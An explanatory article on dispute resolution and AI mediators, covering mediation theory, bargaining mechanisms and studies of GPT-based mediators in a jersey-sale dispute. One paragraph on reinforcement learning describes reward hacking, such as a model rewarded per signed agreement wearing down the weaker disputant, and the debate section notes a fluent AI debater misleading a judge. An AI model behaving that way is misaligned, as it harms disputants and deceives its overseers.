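# Training AI to mediate and judge disputes between people and between AI systems

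## What mediators, arbitrators and judges do

Dispute resolution is the practice of ending disagreements by consent or by decision rather than by force. Department of Justice Canada's *Dispute Resolution Reference Guide*, a manual for government lawyers, groups the methods by whether the parties settle the matter themselves, ask an outsider to help them settle it, or ask an outsider to settle it for them. Until recently the outsider was always a person, but developers now also give the job to language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. The parties can be AI systems too, for instance when two software agents bargain for their owners. In a procedure called debate, researchers have two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can learn from the argument.

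### A quarrel over a jersey

For *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) wrote a dispute between a buyer and a seller for volunteers to act out over text chat. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew, expecting a Kobe Bryant jersey, but received one with no particular player on it. The seller answers that the listing never promised a player and that all sales are final. Each then posts a bad review of the other. The volunteers get different versions of events so that they will argue over facts. As *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) summarises the scripts, the buyer reads that the wrong item came, while the seller reads that the buyer bought a generic jersey and is now complaining about it.

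Part of this dispute is about facts and rights: whether the listing named Kobe Bryant, and whether the no-refunds rule covers this sale. What the two people want doesn't affect the answers to these questions. Evidence can help answer them, but it can be hard to get. In one conversation that Hale and colleagues print, the seller offers a link to the listing, and the buyer replies that the seller changed the page after the sale.

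The other part concerns interests, meaning the terms each side would accept. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses the same dispute and divides it into four issues: the refund (none, partial or full), the buyer's review, the seller's review, and apologies. Each side divides 100 points among the things it could win, according to how much it wants them. The typical buyer puts 57 points on a refund, 16 on getting the seller's review taken down, 14 on keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 on an apology. Sellers on average put about 39 on avoiding a refund, 30 on getting the buyer's review taken down, and 15 or 16 each on keeping their own review up and on an apology.

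Suppose nothing changes: no refund, both reviews stay up, nobody apologises. The buyer then has 14 points and the seller about 55. Now suppose the seller gives a partial refund, both take down their reviews and each apologises. Counting a partial refund as half the points, the buyer has about 58 and the seller about 65. Both do better, and nobody has had to establish what the listing said. The apologies are more than a courtesy here, since without them the seller drops to about 50 and would rather leave things as they are. (These are averages, of course. A seller who cared only about the money would refuse either way.)

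Disputants usually state positions rather than spelling out their interests this clearly. UC Riverside Ombuds' *Interests, Rights and Power* (2021), a university handout, defines a position as a proposed solution and an interest as the reason for proposing it. The buyer's demand for a full refund is a position. If the buyer wants the nephew to have a Kobe Bryant jersey, sending the right one this week may serve that interest better than a refund.

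Much of this vocabulary comes from *Getting Disputes Resolved*, a 1988 book by William Ury, Stephen Goldberg and Jeanne Brett, who also co-wrote the jersey quarrel. Beyond Intractability (2024) sets out the book's argument in *Reprise*. Disputants can reconcile their interests, determine who is right by an independent standard such as a law or a contract, or use power, which the book defines as coercion. In the jersey quarrel, power is the threat of more bad reviews. Reconciling interests generally costs less and leaves people on better terms, so the book advises trying that first, then rights, and power last.

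The advice is sensible, but an agreement can suit both sides and still be unjust. If the listing did promise a Kobe Bryant jersey, a buyer who accepts half the price back has given up money the seller owed. Mediators and judges therefore have to meet different standards. A mediator does well if both sides freely accept the terms, knowing what they give up, while a judge has to decide correctly, whether or not the loser ever accepts the decision.

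### Who decides, and what binds

In mediation, a third party helps the disputants seek a settlement but lacks "the authority to impose a solution upon the parties", as the United Nations convention on mediated settlements, known as the Singapore Convention, puts it. If the disputants reach an impasse, they remain free to go to court. If they settle, they sign an agreement that, as Department of Justice Canada explains, has the force of a contract. For cross-border commercial disputes, the Singapore Convention also obliges member states to enforce the settlement, with a short list of exceptions. It has been in force since September 2020, according to UNCITRAL's *International Commercial Mediation*. A state may refuse enforcement, for example, if the mediator concealed a reason to doubt his or her impartiality and a party would not otherwise have signed. The convention excludes consumer purchases,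 so it would not cover a settlement over the jersey.

Arbitration is a binding decision by a private third party whom the disputants have agreed to use. Here consent comes at the start, often in a clause of a contract that both signed long before they fell out, and a side cannot take it back because the case is going badly. The disputants choose the arbitrator and much of the procedure. What they get at the end is an award, and they have to live with it. Department of Justice Canada lists the grounds on which a Canadian court may set an award aside: the agreement to arbitrate was invalid, say, or one side had no proper chance to present its case, or the arbitrator decided something that the parties had not submitted. A plain mistake about what the listing said is not among them. (There is also a non-binding kind of arbitration, which works more like an advisory opinion.)

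Like an arbitration award, a court judgment is binding, but its authority comes from the state. One party can sue without the other's agreement, and neither picks the judge. A judgment can also set a precedent for later cases, which a private award or settlement cannot. The Department of Justice Canada therefore recommends court for disputes over the meaning of a statute or the constitution, where people outside the case also need the answer.

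Some processes mix these roles. In early neutral evaluation, an expert hears both sides and gives a non-binding opinion on what a court would probably decide. In "med-arb", a mediator tries first and an arbitrator decides whatever remains unresolved. Game theorists use "mediator" differently, to mean a third party that chooses actions for the players who delegate their decision to it.

### Facilitative and evaluative mediation

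Mediators differ in how much they say about the substance of a dispute. *A Mediator's Style Can Make a Difference*, a guide from the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, describes facilitative mediation as helping the parties negotiate with each other while staying neutral about the result. In the jersey quarrel, a facilitative mediator might ask the seller why the review matters so much, restate the answer without the insults, and invite the buyer to respond. An evaluative mediator offers opinions on the strength of a claim, how a court might rule, or terms that could work. The mediator in a conversation that Hale and Gratch reproduce is gently evaluative when asking, "Seller, maybe you would consider a refund if Buyer returned the item?"

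Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, made the difference between facilitative and evaluative mediation one dimension of a grid for classifying mediators, partly to help parties choose one. The grid provoked a long argument. *Mapping Mediation* (1998) argued that evaluation by a neutral should not be called mediation, though it granted that mixed processes can be useful. A quarter of a century after the grid appeared, Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* criticised practitioners for still using the two labels, and still feeling strongly about which was better, although Riskin himself had criticised the scheme. Practice is less rigid than the labels suggest, and the notes on mediation by UNCITRAL (2021), the UN's trade law commission, allow a mediator to recommend terms if the parties ask.

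The word "evaluative" covers two acts that should be distinguished. One is proposing a settlement, such as a half refund. This concerns the two sides' interests, and they can tell for themselves whether they like the idea. The other is predicting how a court would rule, which concerns their rights. If a mediator predicts that a court would find for the seller, a buyer without a lawyer has little means of checking the prediction. If it is wrong, the buyer may accept a bad settlement even though the mediator has imposed nothing.

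Mediators can also meet one side alone, in a meeting called a caucus. The seller may admit there that half the price would be a fair exchange for getting rid of the review. Saying so in front of the buyer would be foolish, because the buyer would treat it as an opening bid. A mediator who has heard such things from both sides may see a deal that neither side can. UNCITRAL expects the mediator to tell the other side about the private conversation. The parties may agree that the mediator can pass on the substance of what one of them says where that would help, except for anything that party asks to keep confidential.

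Unlike mediators, arbitrators and judges are supposed to hear each side's case where the other can answer it. This makes it awkward for one person to be both mediator and arbitrator, because people speak less openly to someone who may later rule against them. Parties to a med-arb (mediation followed by arbitration) increasingly appoint two different people, Department of Justice Canada reports, and many jurisdictions bar a mediator from arbitrating the same dispute unless the parties agree otherwise.

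### Language models and how developers train them

A language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up enough about language and the world to hold a conversation. The simplest way to make one a mediator is prompting, which means giving it written instructions and the conversation so far, without changing the model itself. Hale and Gratch's prompt, for example, includes the instructions that their human mediators read. Under these instructions, the mediator should let the disputants resolve matters on their own if possible. Reasons to step in are personal attacks, deadlock, a misunderstanding, a demand that the other side cannot meet, and a request for help from one of the parties.

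Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers. Developers continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as transcripts of skilled mediators at work, until its replies resemble those examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it examples to copy. The model produces a reply, some procedure gives the reply a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A program can score arithmetic, but nobody has a formula for a good mediator's message. Developers therefore often show people pairs of replies, record which one they prefer, and train another model, called the reward model, to predict those preferences. Its predictions replace human ratings, which would be far too slow and costly to collect for every reply. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting errors in how the score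 measures success. For example, if a model earned one point for every signed agreement, it could learn to wear down whichever side gives in more easily.

### Why debate belongs here

A third party often knows less about a dispute than the people arguing it. The judge hasn't seen the listing that the buyer and the seller have both seen. The gap is wider in technical cases, where judges very often lack the necessary expertise and have to rely on expert witnesses, according to Department of Justice Canada. It gives this as one reason to prefer arbitration, where the parties can choose someone who knows the subject. This works only as long as such a person exists.

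A facilitative mediator can work despite this kind of ignorance, because the disputants know their own interests and make the decision. It is the main difficulty for anyone who must decide which side is right. Courts address it by letting each side attack the other's case. If the seller swears that the page never changed, the buyer has a strong reason to look for an archived copy, and can then show it to the judge, who would not have known to look for one.

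Debate applies the same idea to AI. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge, usually less able or less informed than the debaters, picks the winner. AI researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Someone who couldn't check a long program line by line may still be able to follow an argument about a single line once a rival system points to it. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend against a capable opponent than true ones, but a sufficiently fluent debater might talk a judge out of the right answer. The debaters also have no refund to win and nothing to trade, so debate can help a judge decide who is correct but can't help the parties agree on terms.

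### From online shopping to language models

Computers entered dispute resolution largely through online shopping. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, traces online dispute resolution to the mid-1990s, when people started to buy things from strangers far away. Courts and conventional mediators were of little use to two people in different places with a small sum at stake. eBay built a pioneering system that took complaints through a series of stages and automated part of the work. Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, early writers on the subject, called the technology a "fourth party", which might support the human third party or replace it. Over the following decades, courts and tribunals also adopted online processes for small claims, traffic cases, family disputes and evictions.

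Legal researchers meanwhile wrote programs to help people bargain. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) describes several of them. ICANS let the parties enter their preferences and used a mathematical procedure to guide them towards agreement. Family_Winner used game theory and repeated offers for a similar purpose. Other programs showed disputants the range of outcomes a court might order, to bring their expectations closer together. These programs addressed both halves of the jersey problem, interests and rights, but they needed preferences or case details in a form they could calculate with, so they could do little with an angry exchange of typed messages.

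Language models can work directly with what the parties type. Researchers working with Utah's online dispute system examined how a model might recognise the stage a dispute had reached and recommend standard messages to the human facilitator. LLMediator, an experimental platform from 2023 built on GPT-4, could reword an inflammatory message in a neutral tone, draft an intervention for a human mediator, or step into the conversation itself. Tan and colleagues later prompted a model to choose how to intervene in a dispute, basing the prompt on a list of thirteen things a mediator might try, such as helping the parties understand each other's views or suggesting a break at an impasse. They took the list from the Canadian government's manual, where it appeared as advice to lawyers.

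## Why a third party without power can help, and where it cannot

A mediator can't make anyone accept anything, and can help only by pointing out terms the disputants overlooked or by changing what each believes about the other. The jersey quarrel is a convenient first example because its points let us calculate how much the two sides overlook.

### Trading what each side values less

KODIS, the collection for which the quarrel was written, contains thousands of these conversations, from more than 75 countries according to Hale and colleagues. About one in five ended with somebody walking away. To score the conversations that end in a settlement, Hale and Gratch add up, for each side,

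U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄

where w is the number of points that the side put on an issue, and ℓ is how far it got its way on that issue, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

Suppose the buyer and the seller split everything evenly. The buyer gets half the money back, and a coin toss decides each review and each apology. Each side can then expect exactly 50 of its 100 points, whatever its priorities. Now suppose they trade instead. The buyer gets the whole refund, the seller gets its way on both reviews, and each apologises to the other. The results below use the typical buyer's weights and the average seller's.

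| Outcome | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 14 | 55 |
| Every issue split evenly | 50 | 50 |
| Half refund, both reviews down, two apologies | 58 | 65 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review down, two apologies | 70 | 61 |

The trade works because the refund matters more to the buyer than to the seller, while the buyer's review matters more to the seller, so each side gives way where it has less to lose. But the buyer prefers the deal in the last row of the table and the seller prefers the one above it, so even after a mediator has found both deals, the two still have to bargain over which to choose.

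Hale and Gratch measure the room for such trades by comparing the two lists of weights. Their "integrative potential" is one minus the cosine similarity of the lists:

IP = 1 − (B · S) / (‖B‖ × ‖S‖)

B · S is the sum, over all the issues, of the buyer's weight times the seller's weight. ‖B‖ is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared weights, and ‖S‖ is the same for the seller. With the issues in the order refund, buyer's review, seller's review, apologies, B is (57, 14, 16, 13) and S is (38.9, 30.3, 15.7, 15.1). The fraction is then 3,089 divided by about 3,353, or about 0.92, so the potential is roughly 0.08. That is low on a scale where 0 means identical priorities and 1 means that no issue matters to both sides. But sellers differ a good deal. A seller who put 10 points on the refund, 60 on the buyer's review and 15 on each of the other two issues would raise the potential to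 0.54, and the trade in the last row would give that seller 90 points while the buyer still had 70.

The measure leaves out the apologies, where no trade is needed because both sides can have one. Participants also earn points for getting an apology but not for withholding one, yet in a conversation that Hale and Gratch print, the buyer refuses to apologise unless the seller admits a mistake. People's priorities also shift. When participants stated theirs again after the dispute, the correlation with their first answers was only 0.58. Finally, the experiment scores a walk-away as zero for both sides, although in the story a seller who walks away keeps the money.

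### What the sides keep to themselves

The human and AI mediators in that experiment could see both lists of weights. Mediators ordinarily have to ask disputants what matters to them, and disputants have reasons to distort their answers. For example, a seller who would gladly refund the money to get rid of the review can refund less by claiming that the money matters enormously.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no procedure can fully solve this. It considers a simple bargain in which one person owns an object and another may want to buy it. Each knows what the object is worth to them and treats the other's value as a random draw from a known range. The draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a sale makes sense. Both people are risk-neutral, and a pound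 is worth the same to them with or without the object.

One would like a procedure with four properties:

- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each side does best by telling the truth, if the other does too.
- Neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts money in.

The theorem is that no procedure has all four.

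In the standard example, both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Without outside money, no procedure can do better than making the sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Both sides shade their prices in their own favor. In equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. So if the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.58, the buyer offers 0.55, and a worthwhile sale falls through. If it is worth 0.8 to the buyer, they trade at 0.6. About 44% of worthwhile sales are lost, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

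A cleverer mediator could not do better, even by asking subtler questions or going back and forth with the two sides. The proof shows this with an argument called the revelation principle. A machine could replace any procedure, however elaborate, by asking each side for its value, working out what a person with that value would have done in the procedure, and announcing the result. If one side could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, and the two sides would not have settled on the strategies they did. A proof about machines that give both sides no reason to lie therefore covers every mediator. Intelligence doesn't help, because the mediator lacks a fact that only the disputant knows and has a reason to misstate.

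A mediator with money can get every worthwhile sale by charging the buyer what the seller says the object is worth and paying the seller what the buyer says it is worth. Neither can improve the price by lying, since each one's price depends only on what the other says. But each gains the full difference between the two values, and the sale creates that gain only once, so the mediator has to fund the second gain. In the standard example this costs 1/6 on average, which equals both the average gain from trading and the smallest subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate. The mediator can't recover it with an entry fee, because a seller who values the object at 1 gains nothing from taking part and would refuse to pay, and the mediator can't tell that seller from the others.

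### Ways round the theorem

Outside money is one way around the problem, though an expensive one. Another is to make participation compulsory. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed procedures that elicit honest answers and reach efficient outcomes without a subsidy. But, as Myerson and Satterthwaite point out, some people who know their own values would expect to lose under these procedures and would stay away if they could. This is one argument for agreeing on a procedure in a contract, before anyone knows which side of a dispute they will be on. A third way is to use independent information. A mediator who could learn the two values without asking the parties, for example from a company's accounts, wouldn't need to reward anyone for honesty.

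The theorem also has limits. If the buyer is certain to value the object more than the seller does, a fixed price between their two ranges of possible values is enough for efficient trade. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. For example, if the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a price of 2 produces a sale whenever the buyer values the object more. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption about money and find that efficient trade is possible if people's preferences do not respond too strongly to what they privately know. With many buyers and sellers, the losses shrink towards zero, according to results reviewed in the same paper, but this does not help two people in a dispute over one jersey.

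Adding issues to a negotiation sometimes helps. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two people and two different assets, again with private values. If one person owns both, full efficiency is impossible when the assets are worth more together than apart, but it can be possible when they are worth less together. If each person owns one asset, the pattern reverses. When two people each hold half of a matching pair, their eagerness to complete it can outweigh what it takes to keep them honest. So whether a mediator can make full efficiency possible by bringing in another issue depends on how the issues fit together and who controls them.

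A settlement resembles a sale in which one side sells the other its claim, so the theorem is a fair warning about disputes too. It doesn't carry over exactly, because it assumes that the two sides' values are independent, and in a dispute both may depend on the same fact, such as what the listing said. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give a reason to be wary of mediators with interests of their own. They consider a broker who controls the only channel between buyer and seller and wants the largest profit. In the standard example, that broker allows a sale only when the gap between their values is at least 1/2, which blocks three quarters of the worthwhile sales.

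### Keeping a strong side in the dark

This sets a ceiling on what a mediator without power can achieve, but the mediator may still get closer to it than the disputants could by talking to each other. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how, for countries on the edge of war. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 30 of it. Each country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its own government knows which. If they fight, countries of equal strength can expect 35 each, while a strong country takes all of the remaining 70 from a weak one.

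War is always wasteful here because it leaves only 70 to divide instead of 100. Yet a strong country that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 from fighting, the average of 70 and 35, so it will turn down an even split. If someone proposed 50–50, there would be war whenever at least one side was strong, which is three times out of four.

Asking each side how strong it is works only if bluffing is risky, because otherwise weak countries will claim to be strong. In this model, the risk is that the third party sometimes gives up when both sides claim to be strong, and war follows. Once each side has privately reported its strength, an arbitrator who can enforce a ruling and a mediator who can only suggest one would act as follows.

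| Reports | Arbitrator's ruling | Mediator's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 62.5–37.5 | 70–30 five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | 50–50 half the time, otherwise gives up | The same |

Without enforcement, a strong country would reject the arbitrator's 62.5, because it would know from the offer that its opponent is weak and would rather fight for 70. The mediator has to either offer the full 70 or conceal the opponent's weakness. When the mediator suggests 50–50, a strong country can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Given how often the mediator suggests this in each case, the chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven, so fighting is worth exactly 50 on average and the country has no reason to refuse. Across both suggestions, a strong country that meets a weak one gets an average of 62.5, the same as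 from the arbitrator.

A weak country gains nothing by bluffing, because it averages 43.75 whether it bluffs or is honest. If it is honest, it gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one. If it bluffs, it gets 62.5 against a weak opponent, but against a strong one it has an even chance of getting 50 or fighting a war that leaves it with nothing.

War breaks out one time in eight under either the arbitrator or the mediator. The paper's main result is that the two are equally good at keeping the peace, which holds generally in the model, not just for these numbers. If the countries talk directly, in the simple kinds of talks that Hörner and colleagues analyse, war breaks out one time in five. A weak country that admits its weakness directly to its opponent always has to hand over 70, so bluffing is more tempting, and the talks have to break down more often to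 deter it.

A mediator's help depends on private meetings, because a mediator who heard both reports in open session would have nothing left to hide. It also depends on the kind of secret each side holds. Hörner and colleagues note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage over direct talks when each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, which doesn't affect how well the other side would do in a war. In legal disputes, what people learn about each other still matters after a settlement fails, because it affects how much they then spend on the case. *Managing a conflict* (2021) finds that the best procedure deliberately creates asymmetries between the parties. A defendant who can produce evidence cheaply, and knows that the plaintiff cannot, expects to need less evidence to win, and both sides spend less.

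Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this theory by having volunteers play a version of the game with a computer as the mediator. The computer followed the optimal rule, which the players knew. They were more honest with the computer than with each other, as the theory predicts, and more willing to admit that they were weak. But they reached peace no more often than when they talked directly.

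One reason is that the scheme is finely balanced. In the numbers above, a strong country that hears "50–50" is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If one weak country in ten bluffs, fighting becomes worth about 50.3. That small gain is enough to make refusal the better choice, and every refusal means a war. Casella and colleagues found that players' mistakes barely reduced their own payoffs but added a lot of conflict. This is a serious problem for putting the theory into practice, because a computer that follows the rule perfectly can't make people follow it too.

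### Whether a mediator should take sides

Hörner's mediator knows only what the disputants report. Many real mediators have their own information and a stake in the outcome. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn the head of the junta, Leopoldo Galtieri, correctly, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milošević gave in.

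Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, explains the difference by asking what each mediator would have said if the facts had been different. Haig sympathised with Britain, and would have wanted Argentina to expect a British attack whether or not one was coming. Less obviously, a neutral mediator who only wants peace has the same problem. Telling Argentina that Britain will fight makes Argentina concede, and concessions make war less likely, so such a mediator would give the warning whether or not it was true, and it therefore carries no information. A mediator who shares your aims, by contrast, would have told you if the other side was bluffing, so you can believe that mediator's advice to give way. The same reasoning applies to smaller disputes. If a mediator who earns a fee for every settlement tells the jersey seller that the buyer is about to sue, the seller has good reason to discount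 the warning.

A mediator can also be too sympathetic. In an earlier version of the paper, Kydd (2002) finds an upper limit on sympathy as well as a lower one, because a mediator who cares more about your cause than you do would urge you to hold out when you ought to settle. Believable advice can even make war more likely. A country that would have made a large concession may instead ask for more if a trusted friend says the enemy is weak.

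A side may accept a mediator who favours its opponent because it wants someone the opponent will believe, as NATO did with Milošević. A country that really is weak has less to gain, since the mediator may expose it, but it may accept anyway if refusing would look like an admission of weakness. Kydd says this depends on convention, because people could also read a refusal as confidence.

Two episodes can't establish much, and these two differ in other ways. By the time Chernomyrdin arrived, NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks. Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little. *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) also describes other formal models that reach different conclusions. Robert Rauchhaus found that biased mediators can work but impartial ones work better. His result differs partly because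 he defines bias as wanting an outcome more extreme than either side's ideal. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam found that biased mediators don't work at all. According to *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, some scholars think a mediator's attachment to one side matters only relative to its attachment to the other.

Salamanca replies that the two models make different assumptions. Kydd's mediator already has the information and says whatever serves the mediator's purposes. Salamanca's mediator has to get the information privately from one disputant, and is committed to a known rule for passing a blurred version of it to the other, who then decides what to do. A biased mediator in this model chooses the rule that is best on average for one disputant. In most cases bias makes no difference, because the same rule is best for both. If the disputant with the information is too likely to be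 the kind that would lie, no mediator can help, whichever side the mediator favours.

A mediator's bias matters when lying is less of a danger but the conflict is severe, meaning that the facts change what the deciding side wants at least twice as much as they change what the informed side wants. A mediator who favours the informed side then protects it by revealing nothing, while one who favours the deciding side can still be useful. Salamanca notes that this fits Isak Svensson's finding that in civil wars, mediators who leaned towards the government helped, while those who leaned towards the rebels had no significant effect. *Biased Mediation*, a 2024 working paper, also finds that moderately biased mediators can be as effective as neutral ones once the parties have accepted them.

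The disagreement is largely about whether a mediator can be held to a rule. Kydd objects that the mediators in models like Hörner's are automatons, because they must sometimes let a war happen when they know enough to prevent it. He argues that no statesman who wants peace would do that. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if mediators can't commit to walking away, but they think some mediators can. Casella and colleagues find such commitment plausible for professionals with a reputation to protect. A computer can follow such a rule, as the one in their experiment did, but outside a laboratory the disputants would need a way to know that it was following the rule they had been shown.

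## How AI mediators handle a conversation between people

Each time a disputant sends a message in a chat, an AI mediator reads the conversation so far, decides whether to step in, and, if so, chooses a kind of help and writes a message. It has to make these decisions because people in a real quarrel send each other full, sometimes furious messages, and nobody tells the mediator when to speak. In game-theoretic models of mediation, by contrast, a disputant sends the mediator a short report, such as "strong" or "weak", and the mediator answers with a proposed split.

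### When to speak, and what to say

Hale and Gratch divided this loop between two OpenAI models. After every message from the buyer or the seller, the smaller model, GPT-5 mini, reads the conversation and rates from one to ten whether a mediator should step in. If the rating is above seven, the larger GPT-5 writes a message and posts it to both sides. Otherwise, the next disputant types. This saves time because the small model answers faster and the large one runs only when a mediator's message is needed.

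Somebody has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, the mediator interrupts people who were about to settle on their own, and if it is too high, one of them may have left before the mediator says anything. Hale and Gratch took seven from trials on recorded disputes, where that setting produced more interventions in the disputes that ended in impasse. In live disputes it made for a talkative mediator, averaging 7.1 messages per dispute, even though the instructions were to let the disputants resolve things themselves if possible. (Human mediators with the same instructions averaged 6.2.)

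GPT-5 chooses the kind of help and the wording in one step. Tan and colleagues separated the two, first having GPT-4o choose one to three of the thirteen interventions on the Canadian government's list. They then had it write a message using the interventions a human had chosen for the same dispute, so that raters could compare the wording alone. In one dispute, B has posted a picture of A on social media and makes fun of A for wanting it deleted. The human chose to calm the exchange and propose a solution, and wrote that B must delete the picture because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. Given the same two choices, GPT-4o asked for respect and suggested that B post a different picture that both would enjoy.

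The rater preferred GPT-4o's message. That is understandable, since mediators aren't supposed to issue rulings and an untrained one may get the law wrong. But if A does have a right to have the picture removed, A wouldn't learn about it from GPT-4o's message.

### How raters judged the messages

Tan and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes, about matters such as undelivered parcels, noise and land, and used them to compare GPT-4o with people. Raters who didn't know which was which judged GPT-4o's choice of interventions at least as good as the human's in 62% of disputes, but that figure includes nine ties. They preferred GPT-4o's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19. GPT-4o had a clearer lead on wording. Raters thought its message was better in 60% of disputes and at least as good in 84%. A check found no invented facts in GPT-4o's messages, while the human writers sometimes misunderstood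 the dispute.

The human writers were the researchers themselves, though, and neither they nor the raters had mediation experience. None of them was a native English speaker, which favours a model that writes smooth English. Every dispute stopped after four messages, with the mediator due to speak next, so this 2024 study could not test the mediator's timing or how disputants would respond.

*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined when a mediator should step in, using recorded quarrels over the jersey. Hale, Kim and colleagues extended the work in a March 2026 workshop paper, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded disputes one exchange at a time, seeing only what the participants had written so far, and rated the need for a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in disputes that settled,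 and were higher where participants later reported more frustration. Some of these differences are easy to detect, because the averages include the final exchanges, when a dispute may be visibly falling apart and a warning comes too late to be much use.

The researchers also recruited people online to read recorded disputes message by message and step in where they expected an impasse. For 20 disputes in which both a person and GPT-4 had stepped in, 106 other people compared the two attempts without knowing who had written which. GPT-4's attempts won by 71 votes to 35. But these raters had to guess how the messages would have affected the buyer and seller, who never saw them.

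Hale and colleagues had 98 pairs of volunteers argue live over the jersey, with a third volunteer as mediator. Disputes settled 81% of the time when the mediator said something and 77% of the time when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators had a higher opinion of their own efforts than the buyers and sellers did.

No AI took part in these conversations, but the researchers looked at whether mediators who behaved more like one got better results. They deleted the mediator's messages from each transcript, had GPT-4o mark where it would have stepped in, and measured the distance between the two patterns:

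D = Σᵢ |Cᵢ|, where Cᵢ = (X₁ − Y₁) + … + (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)

Xᵢ is 1 if the human mediator spoke after message i and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ is the same for GPT-4o. Suppose the human stepped in after message 3 and GPT-4o would have waited until after message 5. C, the running total of Xᵢ − Yᵢ, is then 1 after messages 3 and 4 and 0 everywhere else, so the distance between the two patterns is 2. In the half of the disputes where the patterns were closest, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half.

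This result may partly reflect how hard each dispute was, rather than only how good GPT-4o's timing was. In an easy dispute, neither the human nor GPT-4o has a reason to speak, so the distance is zero and the dispute settles anyway. In a bitter one, GPT-4o would have spoken many times, so a human who spoke only once ends up far away from it. A second comparison avoids some of this problem by looking only at moments when the human did speak and checking whether GPT-4o gave the same reason for stepping in, such as a misunderstanding or an unreasonable demand. When the reasons matched, there were also fewer impasses.

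### An AI mediator in a live dispute

In Hale and Gratch's own experiment, the AI mediator took part in the conversation. They recruited 164 people to play the seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. Some disputes had the two-model AI mediator, some had a human volunteer mediator from the same recruitment site, and some had no mediator. Sellers received a $3.50 fee plus a bonus of up to $3, depending on the deal they got, but they received no bonus if either side walked away. In a debriefing at the end, they learned which of the other participants had been AI.

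| Mediator | Disputes | Settled | Ended in impasse | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human volunteer | 50 | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI group has the lowest impasse rate, but chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time (p = 0.53). The experiment is too small to show whether the AI mediator reduces impasses. The results are compatible with an impasse rate anywhere from 25 percentage points lower to 11 points higher with the AI mediator than with no mediator. If the true difference were the seven points seen here, an experiment would need roughly 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

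The effect on emotion was clearer. Hale and Gratch had another model, GPT-4.1, label every message by dividing a total of 1 among six emotions and "neutral". A seller's refusal in capital letters, for example, scored 0.9 for anger. They compared the seller's last message before each intervention with the first one after it. With the AI mediator, the sum of anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 to 0.18, while with human mediators it did not fall significantly. People often calm down on their own after an outburst, so the researchers also had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. The sum did not fall significantly after those points either.

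This result is only as reliable as GPT-4.1's emotion labels. When 255 people labelled 50 of the sellers' messages, their answers agreed moderately with GPT-4.1's on anger (a correlation of 0.58), hardly at all on sadness (0.10) and not at all on fear (0.03). GPT-4.1 therefore measured only anger reasonably well, and the difference between the groups for anger alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Mediators also don't necessarily want disputants to show less emotion. Hale and Gratch cite a survey by Douglas and Coburn in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely.

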